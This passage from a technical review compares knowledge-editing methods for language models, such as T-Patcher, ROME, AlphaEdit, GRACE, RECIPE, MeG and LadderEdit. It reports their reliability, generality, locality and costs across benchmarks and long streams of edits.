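| (3, 4), the mistake | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (3.2, 3.6), a close paraphrase | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| (2.4, 1.8), a looser paraphrase | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0 |
| (2, 1), unrelated and protected | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0), unrelated and not in the sample | 0.24 | −0.40 | 0 |

The null-space update preserves the output for the protected vector but changes the output for (2, 0), which lies outside the protected direction. The patch's threshold keeps it from activating on both unrelated vectors, but also on the looser paraphrase. A real layer can have far more protected directions, since Llama-3 8B has 14,336 activations per feed-forward layer.

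These weight editors all change layers below the last one, which is probably why ROME and MEMIT did much better than T-Patcher on questions with a reasoning step.

### Training a network to write the edit

KE, MEND and IBKE also change the model's weights, but they compute the change with a second network trained in advance on many example edits. KE's network takes the edit as input and predicts the weight update directly. In 2023, Yao and colleagues measured KE's reliability at only 13% on GPT-J with the CounterFact dataset.

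MEND starts from the fine-tuning gradient. For one token, this gradient is the product of the two vectors $a_e$ and $g$, so MEND's network only has to transform those two vectors and multiply the results. In a layer of Llama-3 8B, the network handles about 18,000 numbers instead of the gradient's 59 million. In the same 2023 test, MEND's reliability was 74%.

IBKE, which Chen and colleagues proposed in December 2025, adds a bottleneck between the gradient and the weight change. It compresses the gradient vectors for the whole edit into ten vectors of 1,920 numbers each. It uses this summary to adjust the original gradient vectors and to give each token a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the token contributes. On Qwen3-8B, it applies the resulting changes to layers 18 to 20.

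Three losses train the network. One rewards the right answers on questions that the edit should affect, and one penalises changes on questions that it shouldn't. The third adds random noise to the summary and penalises it for carrying more information than it needs, so that the network doesn't memorise details of its training edits that don't apply elsewhere. For instance, when the network was trained on literature and tested on biology, this bottleneck raised reliability by 4.5 points. But reliability, generality and locality all fell when Chen and colleagues compressed the summary too much by raising the weight on the third loss from 0.1 to 10.

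T-Patcher has no equivalent of the first of these losses, which directly rewards a correction for carrying over to other questions. But the learned editors need suitable training examples to use this loss, and each IBKE training run took three to seven days on two GPUs. The weight change also cannot be switched off once it is applied. KE and MEND broke down in the 2023 sequential tests because their networks had learned to edit only the original model.

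### Keeping corrections outside the model

SERAC uses a trained classifier to match inputs to stored corrections, and a second, smaller model answers the matched inputs. The original model answers all other inputs, so the corrections don't affect them. If the classifier matches an input by mistake, the weaker model writes the whole answer. SERAC also retrieves only one correction at a time, so it does poorly on questions that depend on several edits. On MQuAKE with Qwen3-8B, its generality was 14.65, below the unedited model's 25.01.

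For each correction, GRACE saves the vector that a chosen layer receives when the model makes the mistake, along with a replacement output that leads to the right answer. When a later input to that layer lies within a set radius of a saved vector, GRACE substitutes the stored output. Otherwise the layer works as before.

In the two-dimensional example, a radius of 1 around (3, 4) includes the close paraphrase, at a distance of 0.45, but not the looser one, at 2.3. GRACE's boundary is closed on all sides, unlike a patch's straight one. This gives GRACE excellent locality, but a small radius excludes most rewordings. On CounterFact with Qwen3-8B, GRACE had a locality of 99.99 and a generality of 2.29, compared with a generality of 2.30 for the unedited model.

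RECIPE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, also looks up a stored correction, but it passes the correction to the model as part of the input:

1. A text encoder turns each new fact into a vector for searching.
2. A small network turns that vector into three "continuous prompts", which have the same size as the model's word vectors but needn't match any real word.
3. When a question arrives, RECIPE compares its vector with those of all stored facts and with a trained reference vector, the "knowledge sentinel".
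4. If the best fact matches better than the sentinel, RECIPE places that fact's three prompts in front of the question. Otherwise it leaves the input alone.

The sentinel acts as a threshold that varies with the question. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a fixed threshold, generality after 1,000 edits fell from 92% to 87% and locality from 95% to 89%, averaged over three datasets.

IKE writes the new fact and some examples into the prompt, so its success depends on how well the model follows the prompt. On CounterFact, IKE's reliability was 99% on GPT-NeoX-20B but 50% on OPT-13B. The added text can also influence answers to unrelated questions. On GPT-J, IKE's locality was 59% on zsRE and 36% on CounterFact.

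IKE's examples may matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues tested RECIPE with the plain text of the fact in front of the question instead of its continuous prompts, reliability was 27.4%, almost the same as with no editing. They used Llama-2 and different questions, so this isn't a direct test of IKE, but it suggests that a model can fail to use a bare fact in its prompt.

### A direct comparison on Qwen3-8B

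The December 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues are the broadest comparison that includes both T-Patcher and a fairly recent model. As before, generality and locality use the lenient top-five rule. "Average" is the mean of the three scores.

| Editor | UniEdit: reliability | Generality | Locality | Average | zsRE: reliability | Generality | Locality | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
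| Unedited | 32.5 | 45.7 | 100.0 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 38.0 | 100.0 | 55.2 |
| T-Patcher | 87.6 | 49.2 | 92.7 | 76.5 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.8 | 68.9 | 96.4 | 88.4 | 99.7 | 95.4 | 99.6 | 98.3 |
| ROME | 94.4 | 64.9 | 96.4 | 85.2 | 98.6 | 91.6 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.7 | 64.2 | 99.1 | 86.3 | 98.0 | 85.3 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 64.1 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 38.0 | 100.0 | 79.1 |
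| SERAC | 98.2 | 81.8 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 94.3 | 89.9 | 99.8 | 94.6 |
| MEND | 94.5 | 71.2 | 95.4 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| IBKE | 97.1 | 96.2 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 96.8 | 95.0 |

T-Patcher has the lowest average on UniEdit, mostly because its corrections barely carry over to related questions. On zsRE, its average beats only GRACE's. GRACE's average of 79.1 overstates how well it edits, since its corrections carried over to almost none of the zsRE paraphrases and an editor that does nothing would score 55.2 thanks to perfect locality.

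GRACE gained about 18 points of generality on UniEdit, which is surprising because its corrections are so narrow. UniEdit's long answers might explain the gain. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the first part of the answer, which may make the hidden vectors for two phrasings similar enough to fall within GRACE's radius. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

IBKE's lead on UniEdit is weak evidence that it is better than its rivals, because Chen and colleagues proposed IBKE themselves and trained it, along with MEND and SERAC, on UniEdit's training set of about 207,000 entries. On zsRE, IBKE's average was lower than that of fine-tuning, ROME or MEND. On CounterFact, its locality was 77.5, slightly worse than T-Patcher's 79.8.

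The learned editors improved substantially with a little relevant training data. When Chen and colleagues added 512 training examples each from CounterFact, zsRE and MQuAKE, IBKE's CounterFact generality rose from 55 to 84 and its locality from 77 to 94. SERAC's generality rose from 42 to 76. An engineer who can collect a few hundred examples of the kinds of errors users report could therefore expect these editors to work much better.

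Fine-tuning beats T-Patcher in every column of the table, without any of this training. It was less dependable on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where its CounterFact locality was 41, compared with 63 for T-Patcher. More importantly, the comparison doesn't include long streams of edits, where fine-tuning has usually done badly.

### What happens over long streams

The RECIPE paper provides the best comparison of T-Patcher with its rivals over many edits. The table gives the zsRE results on Llama-2 7B.

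| Editor | Reliability, 1 edit | Reliability, 1,000 edits | Generality, 1,000 edits | Locality, 1,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 47.86 | 14.66 | 12.61 | 2.69 |
| ROME | 53.49 | 1.54 | 1.48 | 0.63 |
| MEMIT | 49.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| MEND | 73.86 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| T-Patcher | 86.35 | 44.72 | 41.38 | 4.38 |
| GRACE | 99.20 | 42.04 | 33.42 | 96.73 |
| RECIPE | 99.40 | 96.30 | 95.27 | 99.98 |

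T-Patcher kept far more of its corrections than fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT or MEND, but it was almost as bad as they were at leaving unrelated answers unchanged. RECIPE did well on every measure, but its inventors tested it, so the result calls for some caution.

Some of the rivals' scores look unusually low. ROME and MEMIT succeeded on only about half of single edits here, but on 99% in Yao and colleagues' tests with GPT-J. GRACE's reliability fell to 42% after 1,000 edits, while Eskandar and colleagues report 100% after the same number on Llama-3 8B. These tests used different models and probably different settings.

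#### Weight editors in 2026

Newer tests confirm that ROME and MEMIT can't handle long streams of edits, but their successors do much better. Eskandar and colleagues applied zsRE edits to Llama-3 8B one at a time. The table gives the average of reliability, generality and locality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edits | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | LOKI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
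| 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

LOKI chooses which layers to change for each edit, and it protects old knowledge without sampling any text. In Llama-3 8B, the value matrix turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 outputs, so at least 10,240 independent directions in the activations have no effect on the output. LOKI makes each edit respond only to those directions. The protection is incomplete because ordinary text can also have activations along them, which did nothing before the edit but now shift the output. In tests by LOKI's developers, locality after 1,000 edits was 0.88 with this protection and 0.49 without it.

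LOKI also doesn't need the preparation that AlphaEdit requires, which took about 56 hours on one GPU for Llama-3 8B. AlphaEdit performed particularly poorly on SelfCheckGPT, a dataset for correcting hallucinated text. After 600 edits to Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit's locality was 0.05, compared with 0.85 for LOKI.

In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B. MEMIT's reliability fell to 9% and its locality to 0.1%, while AlphaEdit had 92% reliability, 26% generality and 75% locality. In their tests of general skills, MEMIT's accuracy fell towards zero after 2,000 edits. Their own editor, SCAN, preserved these skills through 3,000 edits, but it leaves the original weights frozen, so its success is not evidence for rewriting them.

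AlphaEdit's results vary widely between studies, partly because the number of edits per update differs. For example, editing 1,000 facts in groups of 100 changes the weights only ten times. The geometry-aware editor of Liu, Liu and colleagues is called GEDIT, and *More Edits, More Stable* introduced StableEdit. The table below gives AlphaEdit's reliability in the tests published with each editor.

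| Tests | Model and dataset | Edits | Edits per update | Updates | AlphaEdit's reliability (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN | Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 91.9 |
| StableEdit | Llama-3 8B, zsRE | 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 86.1 |
| StableEdit | Llama-3 8B, FEVER | 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 6.4 |
| StableEdit | Mistral 7B, zsRE | 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.0 |
| LOKI | Llama-3 8B, zsRE | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 76 |
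| GEDIT | GPT-J, CounterFact | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 83.7 |
| GEDIT | Llama-3 8B, CounterFact | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0 |

The model and the dataset clearly matter too. But the GEDIT tests varied the group size on the same edits, and AlphaEdit no longer failed completely on Llama-3 when the groups were larger. The single-edit rows are the relevant ones for T-Patcher's original task, which is to correct each error as it turns up.

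GEDIT kept working through all 10,000 single edits. It blocks changes in the directions that ordinary text uses most and adjusts the protection strength for each edit. Adding only the blocking to AlphaEdit raised its reliability on Llama-3 from 0 to 78%. However, GEDIT's edits still harmed GPT-J, whose accuracy on unrelated CounterFact prompts fell from 14.3% to 6.1%.

#### Lifelong normalisation

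RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit, the weight editors with the longest successful runs, share a step that *More Edits, More Stable* calls lifelong normalisation. For each edit, they take the activations entering the edited layer and the gradient at its output, and rescale them using their running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. They then compute a weight change with a penalty on its size.

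Subtracting the mean removes what the edits have in common. Suppose four gradients are (5, 1, 0), (5, 0, 1), (5, −1, 0) and (5, 0, −1). The first two point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so their updates would add up along the shared direction. Subtracting the mean of all four, (5, 0, 0), turns the first two into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. Measurements on GPT-J are consistent with this explanation, since successive updates were close to perpendicular with normalisation but not without it.

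The running mean becomes more accurate as edits arrive, so early edits can make later ones work better. StableEdit uses this by making some practice edits first. The mathematical argument for stability relies on the assumption that the gradients' distribution changes more and more slowly as edits arrive. The measured averages support this assumption but don't prove it.

After 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3 8B, RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit each had a reliability of about 90%, and none of them lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated questions. MEMIT's reliability was 0.14%. After 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of changes to Wikidata, the model edited with StableEdit answered 72% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 25% for the unedited model.

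Without normalisation, StableEdit's edits to Mistral 7B were too weak to have any effect. The edited model scored 39.13 on the edits, against 39.14 for the unedited model, and its scores on paraphrases and unrelated questions were also nearly unchanged. The paper describes a "dramatic collapse" without normalisation, but the model did not break down in this test, so the role of normalisation is less clear than that description suggests. A fairer test would increase the size of the unnormalised updates until the edits worked, then check whether the model broke down.

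All of these long runs made 100 edits per update, but 500,000 edits still amount to 5,000 successive updates. Long-term damage is therefore no longer a good general argument against rewriting weights, though it is still a good argument against ROME and MEMIT.

### Where T-Patcher's design still has an advantage

None of the main 2026 tests described here includes T-Patcher, but its mechanism and the older comparisons suggest it is a reasonable choice in a few situations.

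T-Patcher can suit a small classifier whose errors aren't about a particular fact, because it needs only an input and the right label or tokens. ROME has to find a subject's name in the prompt, and most tests of MEMIT and AlphaEdit use edits that name a subject. T-Patcher preserved BERT's accuracy through 998 fact-checking edits, and no newer comparison has shown a better result in that setting.

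T-Patcher also suits someone with no example edits to train on. It needs a sample of ordinary inputs for the memory set, but no second network. GRACE is the closest alternative in these respects. On zsRE with Qwen3-8B, T-Patcher scored 86.8 for generality and GRACE scored 38.0, but GRACE changed almost none of the unrelated answers. T-Patcher's wider trigger is an advantage where users will ask the same question in slightly different words.

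T-Patcher's patches are also easy to remove, but this is a weaker advantage because entries in SERAC's or RECIPE's memory are just as easy to delete.

T-Patcher is a poor choice for facts that the model has to reason with, and IKE or an edit to an earlier layer is more promising. T-Patcher is also hard to recommend for thousands of corrections to a model with 7 or 8 billion weights, because it damaged Llama-2's answers to unrelated questions. An engineer who can prepare training data has good reason to use RECIPE. One who can group corrections could try UltraEdit or StableEdit, which take about a tenth of a second per edit on Llama-3 8B.

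## Which later methods keep the added neuron and repair its weaknesses?

CaliNet, which Dong, Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022, slightly predates T-Patcher and also adds neurons to a feed-forward layer of a frozen model. It trains one small block of neurons on many facts at once. The engineer chooses the size of the block, so the model doesn't have to grow with every fact. However, the facts share these neurons, so deleting one correction would disturb others. Fixing a later error requires retraining the shared neurons, which can undo earlier corrections.

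T-Patcher avoids both problems by adding one neuron per mistake, but its patches miss many related inputs, fire on some unrelated ones, and accumulate. Several later editing methods keep the added neurons, or something mathematically close to them, and try to fix one or more of these weaknesses.

### Training on translations

Si and colleagues' multilingual patch neuron (MPN) method trains each patch on the English input and its translation into a randomly chosen language. In their test of 722 claims, MPN corrected 99% of the Chinese translations, compared with 6% for T-Patcher.

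The main test used all 10,496 FEVER claims. Averaged over the five other languages, accuracy was 87.9% with T-Patcher and 90.9% with MPN. (The paper lists 92.9% for MPN, but its scores for the five languages average 90.9%.) A second version of MPN checks each claim in all six languages before deciding whether to edit. It reached 97.3% but added 4,598 patches, nearly four times as many as T-Patcher. Part of that gain comes from making more corrections rather than from each correction carrying over better to other languages.

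The test on 722 claims measures reach more fairly, because both methods added about 710 patches. But MPN trained on translations into the same languages as the test, so the result doesn't show whether a patch trained on English and French would also work in Chinese. The main test suggests that it often wouldn't. The first version of MPN raised the Chinese score there by 3.4 points. If it had corrected 99% of the 722 claims in Chinese in that test too, the score would have risen by almost seven points, unless the patches also broke correct answers.

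On XNLI, average accuracy in the 14 other languages was 64.6% with T-Patcher and 77.2% with MPN, though MPN again used more than twice as many patches. Accuracy in Thai hardly improved. The model's original training data contained no Thai, so its queries for Thai sentences probably carry too little meaning for a patch to detect.

MPN needs a translation of every mistake, and Si and colleagues tested it only on classification.

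### Combining patches with stored examples

UniKE, the editor that Pan and colleagues designed for models that take images and text, combines new neurons with a store of worked examples:

1. Before any edit, collect questions that the model gets wrong. Run each one through the model with the right answer and again with the model's own wrong answer, and store the resulting hidden vectors.
2. For each edit, train new neurons in the last four feed-forward layers, much as T-Patcher would.
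3. When a question arrives, find the 40 most similar stored examples in each of those layers, and mix their vectors into the output of the attention part.

The stored examples also adjust the new neurons. UniKE computes a direction $\zeta$ that points from the average vector for wrong answers to the average vector for right ones, and adds a multiple of it to each new value:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_p(q) = \mathrm{FFN}(q) + a_p \cdot (v_p + \beta\,\zeta).$$

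A patch learns $v_p$ from a single example and can easily overfit to it. The direction $\zeta$ comes from many examples, so it should make the value more general.

Pan and colleagues edited MiniGPT-4's answers to questions about images to measure what each part contributes. The first row below is close to plain T-Patcher.

| Version | Reliability | Generality, text | Generality, images | Locality, text | Locality, images |
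| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New neurons only | 83.5 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 85.3 | 83.1 |
| Stored examples only | 94.6 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 54.1 | 30.5 |
| Both, without further coordination | 95.9 | 93.2 | 89.6 | 95.2 | 85.3 |
| Full UniKE | 98.0 | 97.4 | 92.8 | 98.7 | 88.8 |

The stored examples make the edit generalize, but used alone, they change most answers to unrelated questions about images. Surprisingly, the combination has better locality than either part alone.

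The full version also sets the stored examples' weight based on their relevance to the question. According to the paper's explanation, less relevant examples get less weight, but the printed formula gives them more. Anyone rebuilding UniKE should check this against the published code.

UniKE doesn't slow the decline over several edits. After 20 edits, its reliability had fallen by 9 points, its generality on reworded questions by 14 and its locality on text by 13. T-Patcher lost about 6, 12 and 3 points on the same measures. UniKE was still ahead on all of them, but its lead in locality on images had shrunk to 1.4 points. It also requires a collection of examples, two trained encoders and a search for every question.

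### Looking up the right patch

RASE, by Han and colleagues, keeps T-Patcher's neurons but stores them in a memory outside the layer. The memory pairs each edit's neurons with a vector that represents the corrected fact. A trained encoder turns each input into a vector, which RASE compares with every stored vector by cosine similarity. If the best match scores above 0.9, or clearly stands out from the next ones, RASE loads that edit's neurons into the last feed-forward layer. Otherwise, it uses the original model without added neurons.

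The layer never holds more than one edit's neurons, so leaks from thousands of patches can't add up. RASE also doesn't need T-Patcher's memory set, because it relies on the search to keep patches away from unrelated inputs.

Han and colleagues tested RASE on top of T-Patcher, using BERT, BART and the long streams from the original experiments. For the last row of each task, they also put a short description of the fact in front of the input and used ChatGPT as a second check on possible matches.

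| Editor | Reliability | Edits kept | Generality | Training accuracy kept | Test accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Fact-checking (FEVER)** | | | | | |
| T-Patcher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| RASE with T-Patcher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.854 | 0.972 |
| The same, with both aids | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| **Question answering (zsRE)** | | | | | |
| T-Patcher | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.912 | 0.948 |
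| RASE with T-Patcher | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| The same, with both aids | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.999 | 0.995 |

In question answering, RASE cut the loss of training accuracy from about 9% to 3%, but in fact-checking it raised the loss from 0.1% to almost 15%. Han and colleagues explain that many FEVER claims differ from an edited claim by only a few words, and the search confuses them. T-Patcher's trigger evidently distinguished such claims much better. Using ChatGPT reversed most of this loss, but it is a second, far larger model that must run alongside the first.

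Generality improved on both tasks. Only the RASE scores come from testing paraphrases at the end of the stream, which is harder, so the difference in testing probably doesn't explain the gain. When Han and colleagues also trained each patch on paraphrases, generality reached 0.97 on both tasks.

Each edit with RASE took about 50 seconds, however many edits came before it. In the same tests, plain T-Patcher took two to three days to make 1,000 edits, far longer than Huang and colleagues reported.

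### Blocks of neurons without a trigger

MELO builds its corrections from LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning a model while its original weights stay frozen. For an input vector $x$, LoRA adds the following to a layer's output, apart from a constant scaling factor:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} (x \cdot a_i)\, b_i.$$

Training changes only the vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the rank $r$ is usually small. Each term is a patch neuron with key $a_i$ and value $b_i$, but without a bias or an activation function. Without these, it has no threshold below which it outputs zero, so a separate mechanism has to switch it off.

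*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a search to decide which added weights to switch on. It trains one small LoRA block for each batch of edits and records a hidden vector for every edit at an earlier layer. Nearby vectors with the same answer form a cluster with a centre and a radius. If a new input falls inside the nearest cluster, MELO switches on the block that belongs to the closest stored edit. Otherwise, the model uses only its original weights.

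On zsRE with T5-Small, a model with 60 million weights, MELO scored 0.98 for reliability, 0.97 for generality and 0.72 for locality. GRACE, which also looks up stored corrections, scored slightly lower on all three. MELO was also about 50 times faster than GRACE, at 2,464 edits per minute.

MELO added only 0.12 million numbers to the model for a thousand edits, because it trained 100 edits together in each block. If each edit had its own block, the same set-up would need 12,288 numbers per edit, about 12 times as many as one patch neuron in a layer of that width. So MELO saves space when corrections arrive in batches, but probably not when each error needs fixing as it turns up.

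MELO can also lose earlier edits, because when a new edit lands close to a cluster with a different answer, MELO shrinks that cluster and deletes any edits left outside it. Yu and colleagues found that a larger starting radius produces fewer clusters, which reduces the computation needed for the search, but causes more of these conflicts and more deleted edits.

### One neuron for thousands of edits

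MeG goes furthest in limiting growth. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, add a single neuron to the model and give it new weights for each question. The method has four steps:

1. For every fact to edit, train one added neuron on that fact alone, and save its weights.
2. Train a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use, to produce those weights from a vector that represents the question.
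3. Train a small "familiarity network" to recognise the edited questions.
4. When a question arrives, check whether it is familiar. If so, generate the neuron's weights and load them. If not, set them to zero.

The third step needs no examples of unrelated questions. Wan and colleagues give each edited question a random label from 0 to 9 and train the network to memorise the labels. The network becomes confident on the edited questions and close rewordings, but spreads its output over many labels for anything else. MeG measures this spread as entropy and compares it with a threshold. Raising the threshold lets in more of both paraphrases and unrelated questions.

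The table shows results on Llama-3 8B when the model writes its own answers, which is a stricter test than teacher forcing.

| Editor and dataset | Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeG, zsRE | 1,024 | 99.9 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| MeG, zsRE | 10,000 | 98.9 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 10,000 | 75.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 |
| MeG, CounterFact | 1,024 | 99.6 | 68.1 | 57.5 |
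| MeG, CounterFact | 10,000 | 98.5 | 46.1 | 61.0 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 10,000 | 86.5 | 39.3 | 9.6 |

Reliability and locality stay high as the number of edits grows, but generality drops by 20 points or more. The generator probably produces the wrong weights for a reworded question more often when it has more facts to distinguish.

Most of the locality comes from the familiarity network. After 10,000 zsRE edits to Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, locality was 91% with the network and 49% without it. A generated neuron still changes many unrelated answers when MeG loads it, and MeG avoids this mainly by not loading the neuron.

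#### How much can one neuron encode?

T-Patcher trains a separate patch for every wrong token. Wan and colleagues tested whether a single added neuron can hold a long answer. They trained one neuron on each of 100 items, with answers of about 100 tokens, and scored the results by similarity in meaning to the correct text. The scores were 98.6 on Phi-2 and 100 on both GPT-J and Llama-3.

The neuron's layer probably matters here, because a patch in the last layer can only push towards one fixed mix of tokens. Wan and colleagues put their neuron in layer 9 of GPT-J, layer 14 of Llama-3 and layer 29 of Phi-2, so later layers can turn the same push into different tokens at different positions. The test shows that a neuron can encode a long text when trained on it directly, but not that the diffusion model can generate such a neuron accurately enough, or that the correction would carry over to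 a reworded question.

Adding the neuron below the last layer may also help with reasoning. After edits for 1,024 MQuAKE instances, Phi-2 with MeG answered 41% of the questions that chain several facts, compared with 6% for MALMEN, a meta-learning editor, and 0.1% for MEMIT. But Wan and colleagues had trained MeG's text encoder on about 2,000 other MQuAKE instances so that chained questions would get similar vectors to the facts behind them, while MEMIT had no such training.

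#### What MeG costs

Preparing MeG for Phi-2 took 3.1 hours for 1,024 edits and 12.8 hours for 10,000, and most of the longer run used four GPUs. Generating the weights then adds about 0.03 seconds per question. A simpler generator cut the training time by 90%, but after 10,000 edits on Llama-3 it lowered generality from 61% to 45%.

MeG's larger drawback is that it learns its edits as a batch. If someone reports an error the next day, both the generator and the familiarity network need more training, whereas T-Patcher can fix the error in seconds or minutes.

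### Expert modules and compressed edits

LEMoE spreads its edits over several added modules, called experts, and routes each input to the ones that should handle it. The December 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues compared it with T-Patcher on four models and four datasets, and LEMoE had higher generality in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Its locality on CounterFact was also better on every model, with the largest gap on Qwen3-1.7B, where it scored 97% and T-Patcher scored 63%.

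But fewer of LEMoE's edits succeeded on the harder datasets, UniEdit and MQuAKE, where its reliability was 5 to 29 points lower than T-Patcher's on every model. Chen and colleagues don't explain why. These tests also provide little evidence about storage, because they don't include the long streams of edits that LEMoE is meant to handle by spreading them over modules.

LadderEdit deals with storage directly. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LadderEdit*, train a full LoRA update for each edit and then store it at the lowest rank that still works. To choose a rank $r$ to try first, they compute

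$$S(r) = \frac{T(r)}{\text{margin} + \epsilon},$$

where $T(r)$ measures how much of the update a rank-$r$ version leaves out, the margin is how comfortably the full update passes its tests, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An update that passes comfortably can afford to lose more detail. LadderEdit takes the lowest rank whose score is below a threshold and checks that version on the edited prompt, on paraphrases and on unrelated prompts. If it fails, LadderEdit raises the rank and checks again.

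In streams of 2,000 edits, a rank of 1 was enough for 81% of the zsRE edits and 76% of the CounterFact edits. A rank-1 update consists of one key and one value for each weight matrix it changes, so these results are good evidence for T-Patcher's basic idea that a correction needs only a tiny addition.

Compression cut the storage for 10,000 edits to Llama-3 8B from 101 to 19 gigabytes, and it did not measurably reduce accuracy in streams of up to 2,000 zsRE edits. Each compressed edit still takes up about 1.9 megabytes, roughly as much as 60 patch neurons in a layer of that model's width.

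LadderEdit doesn't address the problem of corrections that act on the wrong inputs, because its tests assume a perfect search by labeling each question with the edit it belongs to. After 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3, its reliability was 0.94, compared with only 0.55 for MELO, but some of that gap must come from the labels, because MELO had to use its own search in the same tests.

### What has improved on a shared test

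The best-supported improvement is that corrections carry over to more variations of the corrected input. In tests that included T-Patcher, MPN's corrections worked in more languages than T-Patcher's, UniKE's worked on more reworded questions and changed images, and RASE's worked on more paraphrases. The evidence on side effects is mixed. LEMoE affected fewer of CounterFact's neighbouring prompts than T-Patcher did, while RASE preserved more accuracy than T-Patcher in question answering but less in fact-checking.

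MeG, MELO and LadderEdit aim to limit growth or storage, but their published comparisons don't include T-Patcher. MeG would probably do better than T-Patcher after thousands of edits to a large model, given how badly T-Patcher did on Llama-2, but nobody has tested both on the same edits. The successors that were compared with T-Patcher over a long stream of edits were tested on BERT and BART, where T-Patcher needed the least improvement.
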